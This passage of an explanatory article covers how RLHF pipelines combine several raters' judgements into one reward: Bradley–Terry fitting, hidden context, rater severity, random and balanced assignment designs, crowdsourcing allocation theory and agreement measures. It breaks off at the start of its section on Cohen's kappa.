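# Combining several raters' judgements into one reward, and assigning raters at random

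## How raters' judgements become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements of its own responses. Raters score, compare or rank the responses. Developers convert those judgements into a reward, one number for each response, and further training makes responses with a high reward more likely. A rater, also called an annotator, labeller or ranker, may be a person or an AI judge. An item is what a rater judges, either a single response to a prompt or a pair of responses.

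Raters often disagree about the same item. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that the raters for OpenAI's InstructGPT models agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Conflicting judgements have to be combined into one number before they can be used in training.

The training algorithm needs a single number as the reward for each response. The model generates a response, the response receives a reward, and an update changes the model's parameters to make better-than-expected responses more probable. The algorithm uses the reward to set the direction and size of the update, so developers need a rule for converting a split vote, such as three raters for a response and two against, into a number. Raters can't score every new response during training, because training produces responses faster than people can read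 them. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict from past judgements what reward a new response should get.

### From responses to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on answers that people have written. They then collect comparisons of the model's responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they use a reinforcement-learning algorithm to raise the predicted reward. Developers include the second stage because written examples are expensive, and because qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer to imitate. People often find it much easier to pick the better of two responses than to write an ideal one.

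For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. A contractor ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of K responses implies K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four responses gave 6 and nine gave 36. To build the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took a fine-tuned language model, removed its final layer, and trained the rest to output a single number, the scalar reward, for a prompt and a response.

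Training raises the reward but penalises drift away from the fine-tuned model, because a model that drifts freely can exploit the reward model's mistakes. The weaker the penalty, the more a small error in the reward matters. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the formula for the ideal outcome. It follows from this formula that training multiplies the odds of response A over response B by e^(β × gap), where the gap is A's reward minus B's and β grows as the penalty weakens. With a gap of 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of 1.6 at β = 1 and by a factor of 148 at β = 10, so a slight bias in how votes are turned into rewards can make the trained model nearly certain to give one response over the other.

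### The Bradley–Terry formula

Raters mostly supply comparisons, while training needs scores. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It says that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference of their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose response A has a score of 1.5 and response B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

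To fit the scores, the developer uses the formula in reverse, starting with the votes and looking for the scores that make them most probable. If A won 73% of a large number of comparisons with B, the best-fitting difference between their scores would be ln(0.73/0.27), which is again about 1. In practice, the reward model computes the scores from the text of the prompt and response. Fitting adjusts the model's parameters over many thousands of comparisons at once, so a vote on one pair also changes the scores of similar responses.

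The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them. The zero point is therefore a convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the answers written by their contractors averaged 0.

The formula also doesn't distinguish between raters. Liu and colleagues point out that it assumes they all share one preference mechanism. A 73% win rate for A gives the same fitted scores whether each rater chooses A about 73% of the time or 73% of the raters always choose A and the others never do.

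### Open and silent aggregation

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, adds an explicit step to the pipeline. If more than one rater has judged an item, the designer combines their judgements, for instance by majority rule, before fitting the reward model. This aggregation is open because somebody has chosen the rule, a reader can look it up, and anyone who wants to try a different rule can apply it to the individual votes.

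Aggregation also happens when nobody has chosen a rule for it. Suppose 70% of a pool of raters prefer short answers and 30% prefer long ones. A developer collects 1,000 comparisons of a short answer with a long one, each on a different prompt and each from one rater picked at random. No item has two votes, so the data contain no visible disagreement. The reward model still has to give short and long answers one score each, and fitting it to these data scores short answers higher by ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85. The majority's preference for short answers then applies to every user.

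Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the rater's identity in such data "hidden context" because it influences the votes, but developers pool the votes anonymously, so the reward model never receives it as an input. They prove that the fitted reward model then ranks responses as the Borda count, an old voting rule, would. Halpern and colleagues similarly object that calling the fitting "estimation" hides a choice between rules that favour different people.

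Both kinds of aggregation can occur in one pipeline. A developer who takes a majority vote on each item aggregates explicitly, and the reward model then implicitly blends the majority labels of thousands of items, often from different panels. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that trains the language model directly on the comparisons without a reward model, also blends them implicitly because it uses the same Bradley–Terry formula.

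Halpern and colleagues define what the combined judgements should estimate as the probability that a rater drawn at random from the target population prefers one response to the other. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) likewise assumes that a rater is drawn uniformly at random for each query. A real project estimates this probability only if its pool of raters resembles the target population and it assigns work to them in a way that is close to random.

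### A model of one score

To work out what several votes are worth, it helps to split a single score into parts:

score = average + item quality + rater severity + residual

The average is the mean over all items and all raters in the pool. Item quality is how far an item lies above or below the average. Rater severity is a rater's constant tendency to mark low or high, and is negative for a harsh rater and positive for a lenient one. The residual is what remains after these three terms. This decomposition is part of generalizability theory, a branch of measurement statistics. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) applies the theory to AI judges.

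In this formula, "item quality" means the item's mean score over the whole pool of raters, relative to the average. If the whole pool overrates long answers, then length counts as quality. Kishore built such a flaw into a simulated data set, and the checks on reliability (the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between items) did not reveal it.

The calculations that follow use an invented example. A company asks raters to score chatbot responses from 1 to 7, and the average score is 4. The variance is 0.30 for item quality, 0.20 for rater severity and 0.50 for the residual, which adds up to 1.00. If each response gets a single score, each from a different rater, only 30% of the variance in scores comes from differences in item quality.

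A single score can mislead badly under these conditions. Suppose a response is half a point better than the average of 4. A harsh rater (−0.4) with a residual of −0.3 gives it 4 + 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 3.8, which is below average. A lenient rater (+0.5) with a residual of +0.4 gives it 5.4.

The residual combines plain inconsistency, which would come out differently on another day, with a rater's particular reactions to items. For example, a rater who dislikes bullet points will consistently mark down the one response that has them. Separating the two requires each rater to score each item more than once. In Kishore's simulation, three language models scored each of 120 texts five times under each of four wordings of the instructions. The models' particular reactions to texts made up 9.5% of the variance, and run-to-run variation made up 6.7%. *Rating the Raters* (2026) handles something similar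 by correcting severity for each combination of AI rater and survey question.

Comparisons have one advantage over scores, which is that a rater's severity cancels when the same rater judges both responses in a pair. A harsh rater and a lenient one can therefore agree perfectly about which response is better. The comparison still contains the difference in residuals as well as the difference in quality, and the residual is the largest part of the running example.

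### Four sources of disagreement

The score model describes how much raters differ, but the right way to handle those differences depends on their cause. At least four causes need separate treatment.

The simplest error is a slip, where a rater misreads a response, gets tired, or presses the wrong button. Repeat judgements give a rough idea of how often this happens. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If we ignore ties and assume that every vote has the same independent chance of departing from the rater's settled view, that figure corresponds to a slip in one vote out of five (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The sample is small, and some participants may have changed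 their minds. Slips may also come in clusters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the same person may judge differently as working conditions change, in which case an hour of poor conditions would affect a whole batch of items.

Severity is the second cause, and its effect can be large. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found a spread of 219 points between the harshest and most lenient AI judges scoring essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and differences in severity made up 16.7% of the total variance. The 20% in the running example is therefore realistic. Judges are often chosen by how well their scores correlate with human scores, but correlation does not detect severity.

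Raters may also read the instructions differently. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne objects that a rater could take this as a question about company policy, community standards, or the rater's own view. OpenAI narrowed the range of interpretations by answering questions in a shared chat room and favouring applicants who agreed with its researchers. According to Coyne, Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers in its early project interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

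Finally, raters who understand the task perfectly may still want different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. These users have made no mistake, but they outvote the few who need the grant.

When several raters judge an item and their slips are independent, averaging their judgements divides the variance from slips by the number of raters. The same holds for severity and for particular reactions if raters are picked at random separately for each item. In the running example, using two raters per item cuts the severity variance from 0.20 to 0.10 and the residual variance from 0.50 to 0.25, while the quality variance stays at 0.30. Asking the same rater twice helps much less, because it reduces only the variance from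 slips. In Kishore's simulation, five runs of one model raised the reliability of the ranking from 0.74 to 0.78, whereas one run from each of three models raised it to 0.87.

Averaging is less useful when raters disagree because they interpret the instructions differently or hold different values. Adding raters makes the mean more stable, but it settles on the pool's mix of interpretations or values. If half the raters reward caution because they think the instructions demand it, adding a thousand more from the same pool will only make the estimate of that split more precise. Clearer instructions are the remedy for differing interpretations, but differing values require a decision about whose preferences should count, and collecting more ratings can't settle that.

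Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, draw a similar list of causes from 132 publications and ten interviews. Their error, ambiguity and subjectivity correspond to slips, readings and values. They don't list severity separately, but they add items that contain too little information to judge and raters from outside the intended population, such as an AI system answering a question about human taste. They also report that some managers treat all low agreement as rater error, so they reject the work and withhold the pay but leave ambiguous instructions unchanged.

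A split vote looks the same whatever caused it, so the cause is hard to diagnose. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked raters' mouse movements as they read, to try to distinguish differences of opinion from low confidence or careless work. A simpler method is to have some raters repeat some items. A rater who contradicts their earlier vote probably made a mistake or was unsure, while two raters who each stand by opposite votes have a real difference of opinion.

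### How many votes published pipelines collect

InstructGPT relied almost entirely on silent aggregation. Most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor, to limit costs, and single labels are still typical. *ResponseRank* (2025) used MultiPref, a data set with four votes on every comparison, but trained on only one randomly chosen vote per comparison to imitate typical RLHF data.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five independent votes on each pair of responses for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They kept the three votes that agreed most, dropped the pair if those three lay more than two points apart, and rounded their mean to a whole number. Votes of −2, 1, 2 and 2 would become a 2, and the label would not show that one rater preferred the first response. The published set has 40,476 pairs.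 Raters still used the scale differently. Those from one vendor gave mostly strong preferences and those from another mostly slight ones, though easier prompts may explain part of the difference.

In *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) grouped the five responses to each prompt into five overlapping three-way comparisons, which they gave to different raters. Where the raters' judgements formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), an algorithm treated the responses involved as tied. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) gathered judgements from at least ten people on each of 2,582 prompts, enough to see how opinion divides on a single prompt.

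On a fixed budget, collecting more votes per item means labelling fewer items. *MER 2026* (2026), a competition on recognising emotions in video, offers one training set with majority labels for 574 items and another with single votes on 2,096. For its test set, the organisers had three randomly selected raters judge each of 1,000 items and kept only the 380 with a consensus.

Some pipelines of 2026 collect no votes. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of training, takes its rewards from an existing open model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), fewer than 20 trained raters did the human labelling behind that series, and AI systems extended the work to millions of pairs. A developer who follows the recipe adopts that small group's preferences and the method used to turn its votes into scores.

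## Assigning raters to items at random

Differences in rater severity average out only if they are unrelated to the items each rater judges. Random assignment breaks any such connection by letting chance decide which raters in the pool judge which items. Researchers who describe their raters as "random" may instead mean that they recruited them at random or shuffled the order in which the raters saw the responses. These are separate steps, and none of them substitutes for another.

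### Pool, assignment and display order

Recruitment determines whose opinion the votes can represent. Suppose 70% of the raters in a pool prefer short answers, as in the earlier example, but only half of the target population does. If a developer sends each comparison to a randomly chosen member of this pool, the share of votes for short answers will settle near 70%, 20 points above the population's share, however many comparisons the developer sends.

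Few rater pools come close to a random sample. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), which collected separate votes on helpfulness and harmlessness, a data company started with about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who passed a test. Most raters for *Hotter and Colder* (2025), a set of labelled Icelandic blog comments, came from Facebook groups, through advertisements about detecting hate speech that must have appealed to some people more than others. The choice of pool can change many labels. The MultiPref data set has four votes per comparison, from both ordinary crowdworkers and screened experts. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), switching from one group to the other changes half of the decisions on individual items.

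Random assignment protects against a link between raters and items, such as harsh raters getting most of the coding prompts. It only distributes items among the raters already in the pool, so it can't add opinions that none of them hold.

Randomising the display order protects against a preference for a position on the screen. People seem to need this protection less than AI judges do. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges of long videos, people who saw the intended answer in a random slot favoured neither slot, but the AI judges had a preference. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people chose the second response almost exactly 50% of the time. All three language models in the study favoured it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time.

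Shuffling the order of two responses keeps position bias from favouring the same system every time. This matters most when the responses are similar in quality, because position bias is strongest then, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). But shuffling doesn't make the judge any better. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), an AI judge agreed with the human choice in 63.0% of cases when the response that people preferred came first and in 69.3% when it came second. A random order would give the average of the two, about 66%.

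A developer can also estimate the bias. *DIAL* (2026) describes how to treat display order as an extra term in the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B) ± δ))

The judge's position bias, δ, is added to the log-odds of preferring A when A is shown second and subtracted when A is shown first. A judge who picks the second of two equally good responses 60% of the time has δ = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If a new model's responses are always shown second, the developer can't separate δ from quality using the votes, and each response's score is 0.41 too high relative to its rival's. If the order is random, the developer can estimate δ, or even ignore it with little error. For example, when the true scores differ by 1, the better response's win rate averages 72.4% over the two orders, compared with 73.1% for an unbiased judge.

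The same problem arises with more than two options. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) had AI judges rank five responses at a time. The judges ranked a response first 17.9% to 22.4% of the time, depending on its position, whereas unbiased judges would do so 20% of the time for every position. The project therefore drew a new random order for every call. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested judges that pick a score from a list of five and found that the direction of the bias differed between models. Placing each score equally often in each position improved agreement with human scores in 8 of 12 comparisons with a fixed order. The improvements came mainly from the judges with the strongest bias.

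### When each system has its own rater

In the running example, the variance is 0.30 for item quality, 0.20 for rater severity and 0.50 for the residual. The company now wants to compare two chatbots, A and B. It hires two raters, and for convenience one scores all of A's responses and the other scores all of B's.

Each rater's severity has a variance of 0.20, so the difference in severity between two raters has a variance of 0.40 and a standard deviation of √0.40, or about 0.63. Item quality has a standard deviation of √0.30, or about 0.55. The typical difference between the two raters is therefore larger than the typical distance between a response's quality and the average, and the full difference enters the comparison of A with B.

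More responses don't help. With n responses per system, the difference between the two mean scores has an error variance of 2 × (0.30 + 0.50)/n + 0.40. The first part shrinks as n grows, but the 0.40 stays. If the company instead draws a rater at random from a large pool for each response, severity becomes one more source of noise, and the error variance is 2 × (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.50)/n. The standard deviation of the error then behaves very differently in the two designs:

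| Responses per system | One rater per system | Random rater for each response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.04 |

Suppose A is really 0.3 points better, and the errors follow a normal distribution. With one rater per system, the company will pick the wrong system about 32% of the time, whether it collects 100 responses or a million. With random assignment and 100 responses per system, the risk is below 2%.

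An analyst can't detect this problem from the scores alone. One who overlooks the raters and computes a standard error from the 100 scores per system would get about 0.13, when the real figure is 0.65. The analyst would report a clear winner, but a repeat with two other raters might well clearly favour the other system.

In a small study, random assignment may still give A more than its share of harsh raters. Designers therefore often require each rater to score as many of A's responses as of B's. Rater severity then cancels exactly, and the standard deviation at 100 responses falls from 0.14 to 0.13. The improvement is small here, but it requires no extra ratings.

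### One rater for both responses

In the strictest form of this balance, one rater judges both responses to the same prompt. If two different raters score them, the difference between the scores has an error variance of 2 × (0.20 + 0.50) = 1.40. If one rater scores both, the rater's severity cancels and the variance is 2 × 0.50 = 1.00. Separate raters would therefore have to supply 40% more ratings to reach the same precision. Pairwise votes have this advantage because one rater compares both responses, but a project that collects scores and later turns them into pairs has it only if the same rater scored both responses in each pair.

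Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, measured the practical effect of this grouping. They had professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese translation systems, with three translators for every document. They then drew subsets of these ratings to simulate many smaller studies with different assignment rules. They measured the chance that a second study would preserve the order of every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first.

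Giving all the translations of a document to the same rater roughly doubled this chance in English–German, compared with no grouping. A looser rule, which gave each rater an equal number of outputs from every system but from different documents, also helped considerably, though generally less. Equal numbers keep differences in raters' severity from biasing the comparison between systems. Keeping the document constant also removes the effect of a rater's reactions to the text itself, such as a translator's strict views on how a legal document should sound.

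### Crossed, nested and batched designs

In a crossed design, every rater judges every item. In a nested design, each rater or group of raters judges a separate set of items. A common compromise is to divide the items into batches, so that the same group of raters judges every item in one batch and another group judges the next.

A crossed design is good for ranking individual items, because a harsh rater lowers all of them equally. With three raters in the running example, the error variance that affects the ranking is 0.50/3, or 0.17. If each item had its own three random raters, it would be 0.70/3, or 0.23. But in a crossed design the same three people have to rate every item, and the outcome depends on their tastes alone.

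Comparisons are fair within a batch but not between batches, because the difference in average severity between two groups of three raters has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.20/3), or 0.37. Items the developer will compare should therefore go in the same batch. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, followed this rule when they compared five sources of news summaries. They split 100 documents into 20 blocks of five and put all five summaries of each document in the same block, which made 25 summaries per block. Three raters judged each block and nobody judged more than one block, so each task took 60 raters and 1,500 judgements.

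They then used the results to simulate studies in which all the systems were equally good. Each study had 100 documents and three judgements per summary. A standard significance test should raise a false alarm in 5% of such studies, but when the same three raters judged everything, it did so in about 40%. The simulated raters, like real ones, differed in which systems they favoured, and three raters' preferences don't average out however many documents they read. Differences in severity can't explain the false alarms, since each rater judged every system. With 60 raters, the false-alarm rate was still about three percentage points too high.

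Steen and Markert suggest either using a mixed-effects model, which has separate terms for raters and documents, or averaging the judgements within each block and treating the blocks as the independent observations. The second remedy works only if the study used blocks from the start. Most published studies give readers too little information to check. Of the 95 evaluations of summaries that Steen and Markert surveyed, 26 described the design in full, including only 6 of the 49 that used crowdworkers. A description such as "three annotations per summary" for 100 summaries could mean three raters in total or 300.

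Their simulations also favoured nesting over crossing for comparing systems on a fixed number of judgements. Giving each rater their own documents was at least as reliable as having several raters judge the same documents, and usually more so. A second vote on a summary only makes the judgement of that summary more precise, while a vote on a new document also helps to average out the differences between documents. However, a nested design with single votes can't show how much raters disagree, so a developer who wants to calculate an intraclass correlation, or any other measure of agreement, needs more than one rater to judge some of the documents.

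Riley and colleagues built overlap into their English–German data by rotating raters. Raters A, B and C rated one set of documents, raters B, C and D rated the next, and so on through seven raters, so that a chain of shared documents connected everyone. The English–Chinese data came from two teams of three with no documents in common. If one team's scores are lower, that team may be harsher or may have rated worse translations, and the ratings alone aren't enough to determine which.

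Their evidence on workload is mixed. Giving raters equal shares of the items produced more stable system rankings in English–German, but very unequal shares did so in English–Chinese. They attribute the difference to the Chinese data, where raters disagreed more about single documents but agreed more about which systems were best overall, so one person rating a large set would reach much the same ranking as another. They still recommend equal shares, together with training and clear guidelines. This is reasonable, but it rests more on judgement than on the data, because the two language pairs gave opposite results.

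They also tested ways to correct the scores afterwards. The best was z-score normalisation, which subtracts a rater's mean from each of that rater's scores and divides by the rater's standard deviation. They recommend it only weakly, because it helped most in studies that had ignored their other advice. Subtracting a rater's mean is fair if all raters received items of similar quality, which random assignment ensures on average. In the example with one rater per system, normalisation would set both systems' means to zero and erase the difference the company wanted to measure.

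### Random regular assignment

The designs so far treat every rater as equally competent. On an open crowdsourcing platform, some raters answer carefully and others click at random, and the buyer can't tell in advance which are which. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2013) shows how to assign items in this situation and how many raters each item needs.

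The theory assumes that each item has two possible answers, one of which is correct. The correct answer can be defined as the one most of the rater pool would give, so the theory can also cover preferences. Each rater has an accuracy p, the chance of answering correctly, which is the same for every item. In the simplest version, the spammer–hammer model, a "hammer" is always right (p = 1) and a "spammer" answers at random (p = 1/2).

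One number summarises the crowd:

q = E[(2p − 1)²]

The quantity q is the average of (2p − 1)² over all raters, where p is a rater's probability of being right. This square is 1 for a hammer and 0 for a spammer, so in the spammer–hammer model q is the share of hammers. A crowd in which everybody is right 80% of the time has q = 0.6² = 0.36, the same as a crowd of 36% hammers and 64% spammers, whose average accuracy is only 68%. A mixed crowd can make up for its lower average accuracy if the buyer can identify the good raters, because they are much more accurate than the rest.

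The buyer chooses ℓ, the number of raters per item, and r, the number of items per rater. Each item gets ℓ slots and each rater gets r slots, and a random permutation matches item slots to rater slots. The result is a random regular graph, in which every item has the same number of raters, every rater has the same number of items, and the links between them are random. For 1,000 items with ℓ = 5 and r = 25, the buyer needs 1,000 × 5/25 = 200 raters. A rater may draw the same item twice, but this is rare in a large project.

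Random assignment makes it easier to judge raters by comparing them with each other. In a batch of 25 items with five fixed raters, each rater is compared with the same four others. If all four are spammers, a good rater agrees with each of them only about half the time, just as another spammer would, so the votes can't be used to tell who is good. Under random assignment, a rater shares the same number of items with up to 100 different raters, who are very unlikely all to be spammers. The algorithm of Karger and colleagues starts by giving all raters roughly equal weight and takes a weighted vote on each item. It then gives more weight to raters who agree with the other raters' weighted vote on their items, and repeats both steps several times. It is related to the older Dawid–Skene method, which also estimates raters' error rates from their agreement with others.

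They prove that this procedure needs on the order of (1/q) log(1/ε) raters per item, where ε is the share of wrong labels that the buyer will accept. No procedure can do fundamentally better. In the spammer–hammer model, even someone who knew who the hammers were would have to guess when an item had drawn only spammers. With ℓ raters per item, this happens with probability (1 − q)^ℓ, and half the guesses are wrong, so the error rate is at least ½(1 − q)^ℓ. An error rate of 1% therefore requires at least 11 raters per item at q = 0.3 and 38 at q = 0.1. Because the number grows only logarithmically, going from 1% to 0.1% at q = 0.3 raises the minimum from 11 to 18.

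Majority voting can need on the order of 1/q² votes per item. In the same spammer–hammer crowd, a randomly chosen rater is right with probability (1 + q)/2. Reaching a 1% error rate then takes about 55 votes per item at q = 0.3 and about 540 at q = 0.1, because a few hammers have to outweigh the chance imbalance in the votes of many spammers.

These comparisons describe the worst crowd for a given q. If all raters are equally accurate, there are no better ones to find, so majority voting scales as well as any other method. The constants in the proofs are also large. The formula requires about 565 votes per item to guarantee a 1% error rate at q = 0.3, although the algorithm did far better in simulations.

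The weighting also needs enough data on each rater. Karger and colleagues found a threshold at (ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² = 1, below which their algorithm did no better than majority voting. To exceed this threshold with five raters per item, each rater must judge at least 4 items at q = 0.3, but more than 26 at q = 0.1. They tested the algorithm with 28 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing marketplace, who compared colours in 50 tasks and had a collective q of about 0.175. The algorithm overtook majority voting at about eight votes per task, compared with the roughly five predicted in theory.

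The threshold was partly a weakness of that algorithm. *Optimal Inference in Crowdsourced Classification via Belief Propagation* (Ok, Oh and colleagues, 2017) kept the random regular assignment but replaced the weighting rule with belief propagation, a general method for combining probabilities across a network. The paper proves that for large projects, belief propagation does at least as well as both majority voting and the earlier algorithm, on either side of the threshold. It also points out that if each rater judges only one item, nothing can be learned about the rater, so majority voting is the best method. Preference data commonly has the opposite extreme, one vote per item, so ℓ − 1 is zero and no two raters judge the same item. Assigning the items at random still protects such data from bias, but the developer can't find careless raters by comparing votes.

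### Adapting the assignment as votes arrive

In an adaptive scheme, a buyer can wait for the first answers and then send more raters to the items that remain unclear. Karger and colleagues proved that, in their model, even the best adaptive scheme needs on the order of (1/q) log(1/ε) raters per item against the worst crowd of a given quality q, which is the same scaling as an assignment fixed in advance.

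The result depends on raters being anonymous and transient. The buyer can't call a good rater back, so finding one has no lasting benefit. If the buyer can recognise raters and reuse them, it can look for good ones first and then give them most of the work. Karger and colleagues conclude that a trustworthy system of worker reputations would be essential to make adaptive schemes worthwhile. Companies that train AI models often have contracted raters with stable accounts, so their situation is closer to the one where raters can be reused.

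The result also doesn't rule out gains with a particular crowd, and Karger and colleagues themselves give a counterexample. Suppose a buyer divides 10,000 items into 100 groups of 100, and gives the first group to one new rater after another until two of them agree on all 100 answers. Two spammers would agree on all 100 with a probability of only 2^−100, so the two are almost certainly hammers, and the buyer can accept their answers and move on to the next group. In a spammer–hammer crowd, the error rate of this scheme goes to zero as the project grows, which no fixed assignment can achieve. But the scheme fails if no rater is perfect, because even two honest raters who are each right 95% of the time will almost never agree on 100 items in a row.

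A more practical exception arises when items differ in difficulty. In *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, Khetan and Oh (2016) dropped the assumption that all items are equally hard and gave each item a clarity λ, which is 1 if all perfect raters would give the same answer and 0 if they would split evenly. An assignment fixed in advance has to provide enough raters for the least clear items, so its cost grows with 1/λmin, where λmin is the lowest clarity in the set. The cost of an adaptive scheme grows with the average of 1/λ over all items. If a third of the items have λ = 1, a third have λ = 1/4 and a third have λ = 1/16, the average of 1/λ is 7 and the maximum is 16, so adapting should cut the cost by a factor of about 2.3.

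Their adaptive scheme works in rounds, collecting a few answers on every item, settling the items with a clear verdict, and sending only the rest to new raters. In a simulation with 1,800 items of these three kinds and 30% hammers, the fixed assignment needed 360 answers per item to reach an error rate of 0.2%, and the adaptive scheme needed 180. Preference data sets usually have far fewer, between one and five votes per item, so the reduction at that scale is uncertain.

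Khetan and Oh assume that an evenly split item is hard but has a right answer that more votes will reveal. In preference data, an even split may instead mean that people like the two responses equally. An adaptive scheme would spend most of its budget on such pairs, even though there is hardly any preference to find.

### How randomness breaks in practice

Raters on open platforms usually choose their own tasks. Some pick what interests them and others pick what is quick, so who rates an item depends on what kind of item it is. A project can easily reduce this problem by uploading its batches in random order. Karger and colleagues note that this randomises who picks up which batch.

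The link between rater and item is strongest when people write their own prompts and then judge the responses, as when a chatbot asks its users which of two answers they prefer. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this as confounding, where a hidden cause affects both what a person judges and how they judge it. Medical experts, for example, ask about more specialised topics and also prefer more technical answers. A reward model trained on their votes can't separate the effect of the topic from the effect of who asked.

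They tested the effect on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, where one set of raters judged helpfulness on ordinary requests and another judged harmlessness on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. They used artificial labels to create versions of the data in which the rater's objective matched the type of prompt always, often, or only half the time, as it would by chance. The reward models received the objective as an input. When the match was perfect, all three types of reward model they tried scored just below 55% on mismatched cases, such as predicting which answer to a provocative prompt a helpfulness rater would prefer, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy on these cases rose when the objective and prompt type matched less often. Better model designs also helped, except when the two kinds of rater had never judged the same kind of prompt.

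When raters choose their own items, item features become correlated with who rated them. Under random assignment, a rater who did 5% of all the work should also have done about 5% of the coding items. If there are 400 coding items, that is 20, with a standard deviation of about 4. A rater with 35 is more than three standard deviations above that, and several such raters would mean that the assignment wasn't random.

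A second problem is that a few fast raters do most of the work. Karger and colleagues observe that when raters may do as much as they like, a few eager ones complete an enormous number of tasks. In *Hotter and Colder*, 170 raters supplied an average of 113.7 labels each, but the median was 27.5. A gap like this between mean and median is the easiest sign of the problem to look for. Later tasks also had fewer raters, and *Hotter and Colder* suggests shuffling the order of tasks for each person.

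Suppose that in a pool of 20 raters, two do 40% of the work each and the other 18 share the remaining 20%. The squares of the shares add up to about 0.32, and 1/0.32 is about 3, so the tastes in the data depend on chance as much as if three people had shared the work equally. A cap on the number of items per rater prevents this, but the project takes longer once the fast raters reach their limit.

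Developers often can't run these checks because they lack the records. For *Safe RLHF*, the data company assigned the tasks. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that rater identities are not reliably available in preference data and that logs of who received which task are often missing. A developer can ask in the contract for the identities, the logs and the time of each vote. The times matter because a difficult week affects everyone working that week. If all the votes on one topic come from that week, assigning raters at random within it doesn't separate the effect of the topic from that of the working conditions.

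### Routing items by expertise

Some projects send coding questions to programmers and medical questions to doctors instead of assigning raters at random, because a rater who can't follow a proof, for example, has to judge it by its style. *Skywork-Reward-V2* acknowledges that human raters may not be experts in every kind of mathematics and coding problem. *Online Decision Making in Crowdsourcing Markets* (2013), a review of theory, cites results in which matching tasks to workers as answers come in works better than a fixed assignment when both tasks and workers are diverse.

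Routing links topic and rater group nearly perfectly in the data, so it confounds the two in the same way as self-selection. The main worry is raters' taste, which doesn't cancel within each pair as severity does. If only doctors judge medical answers and doctors like technical language, the reward model will favour technical language on medical questions, including those that worried patients ask.

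Routing to experts is therefore easiest to justify when an item has a correct answer that experts can find and others can't, such as whether a program runs or a dose is safe. It is much harder to justify for tone, length or level of detail, where experts are another group with preferences. Many items involve both, so a project can have experts check the facts and a broader pool of raters say which correct answer they prefer.

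A developer who routes items to specialists can keep most of the benefits of randomness. The developer should still assign items at random within the specialist group. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's conditions for a valid analysis also require every group to have some chance of judging every kind of item. The developer can meet this requirement by sending a random tenth of the items to both groups, and can then measure how often the experts and the general pool disagree. If some of those shared items have known answers, the developer can also check whether the experts are right more often. If they aren't, the project has no reason to pay for them.

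## Measuring how far raters agree

The simplest measure of how often raters agree is raw agreement. For two raters who judged the same items, it is the share of items on which they gave the same verdict. For larger groups, it is the share of pairs of votes that match. If three raters split two to one on an item, one of the three pairs matches, so the agreement on that item is 1/3.

Some projects instead report how often all the raters agreed, which gives a lower figure for the same votes. Suppose three raters choose between two responses and all agree on 40% of the items. The other 60% are two-to-one splits, in which one of the three pairs of votes matches, so pairwise agreement is 0.40 + 0.60/3 = 60%. Three raters tossing coins would all agree on 25% of the items, and 50% of their pairs of votes would match. To interpret a figure of 40% or 60%, the reader therefore needs to know which measure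 it is and what chance alone would produce.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa corrects the raw agreement of two raters for chance:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

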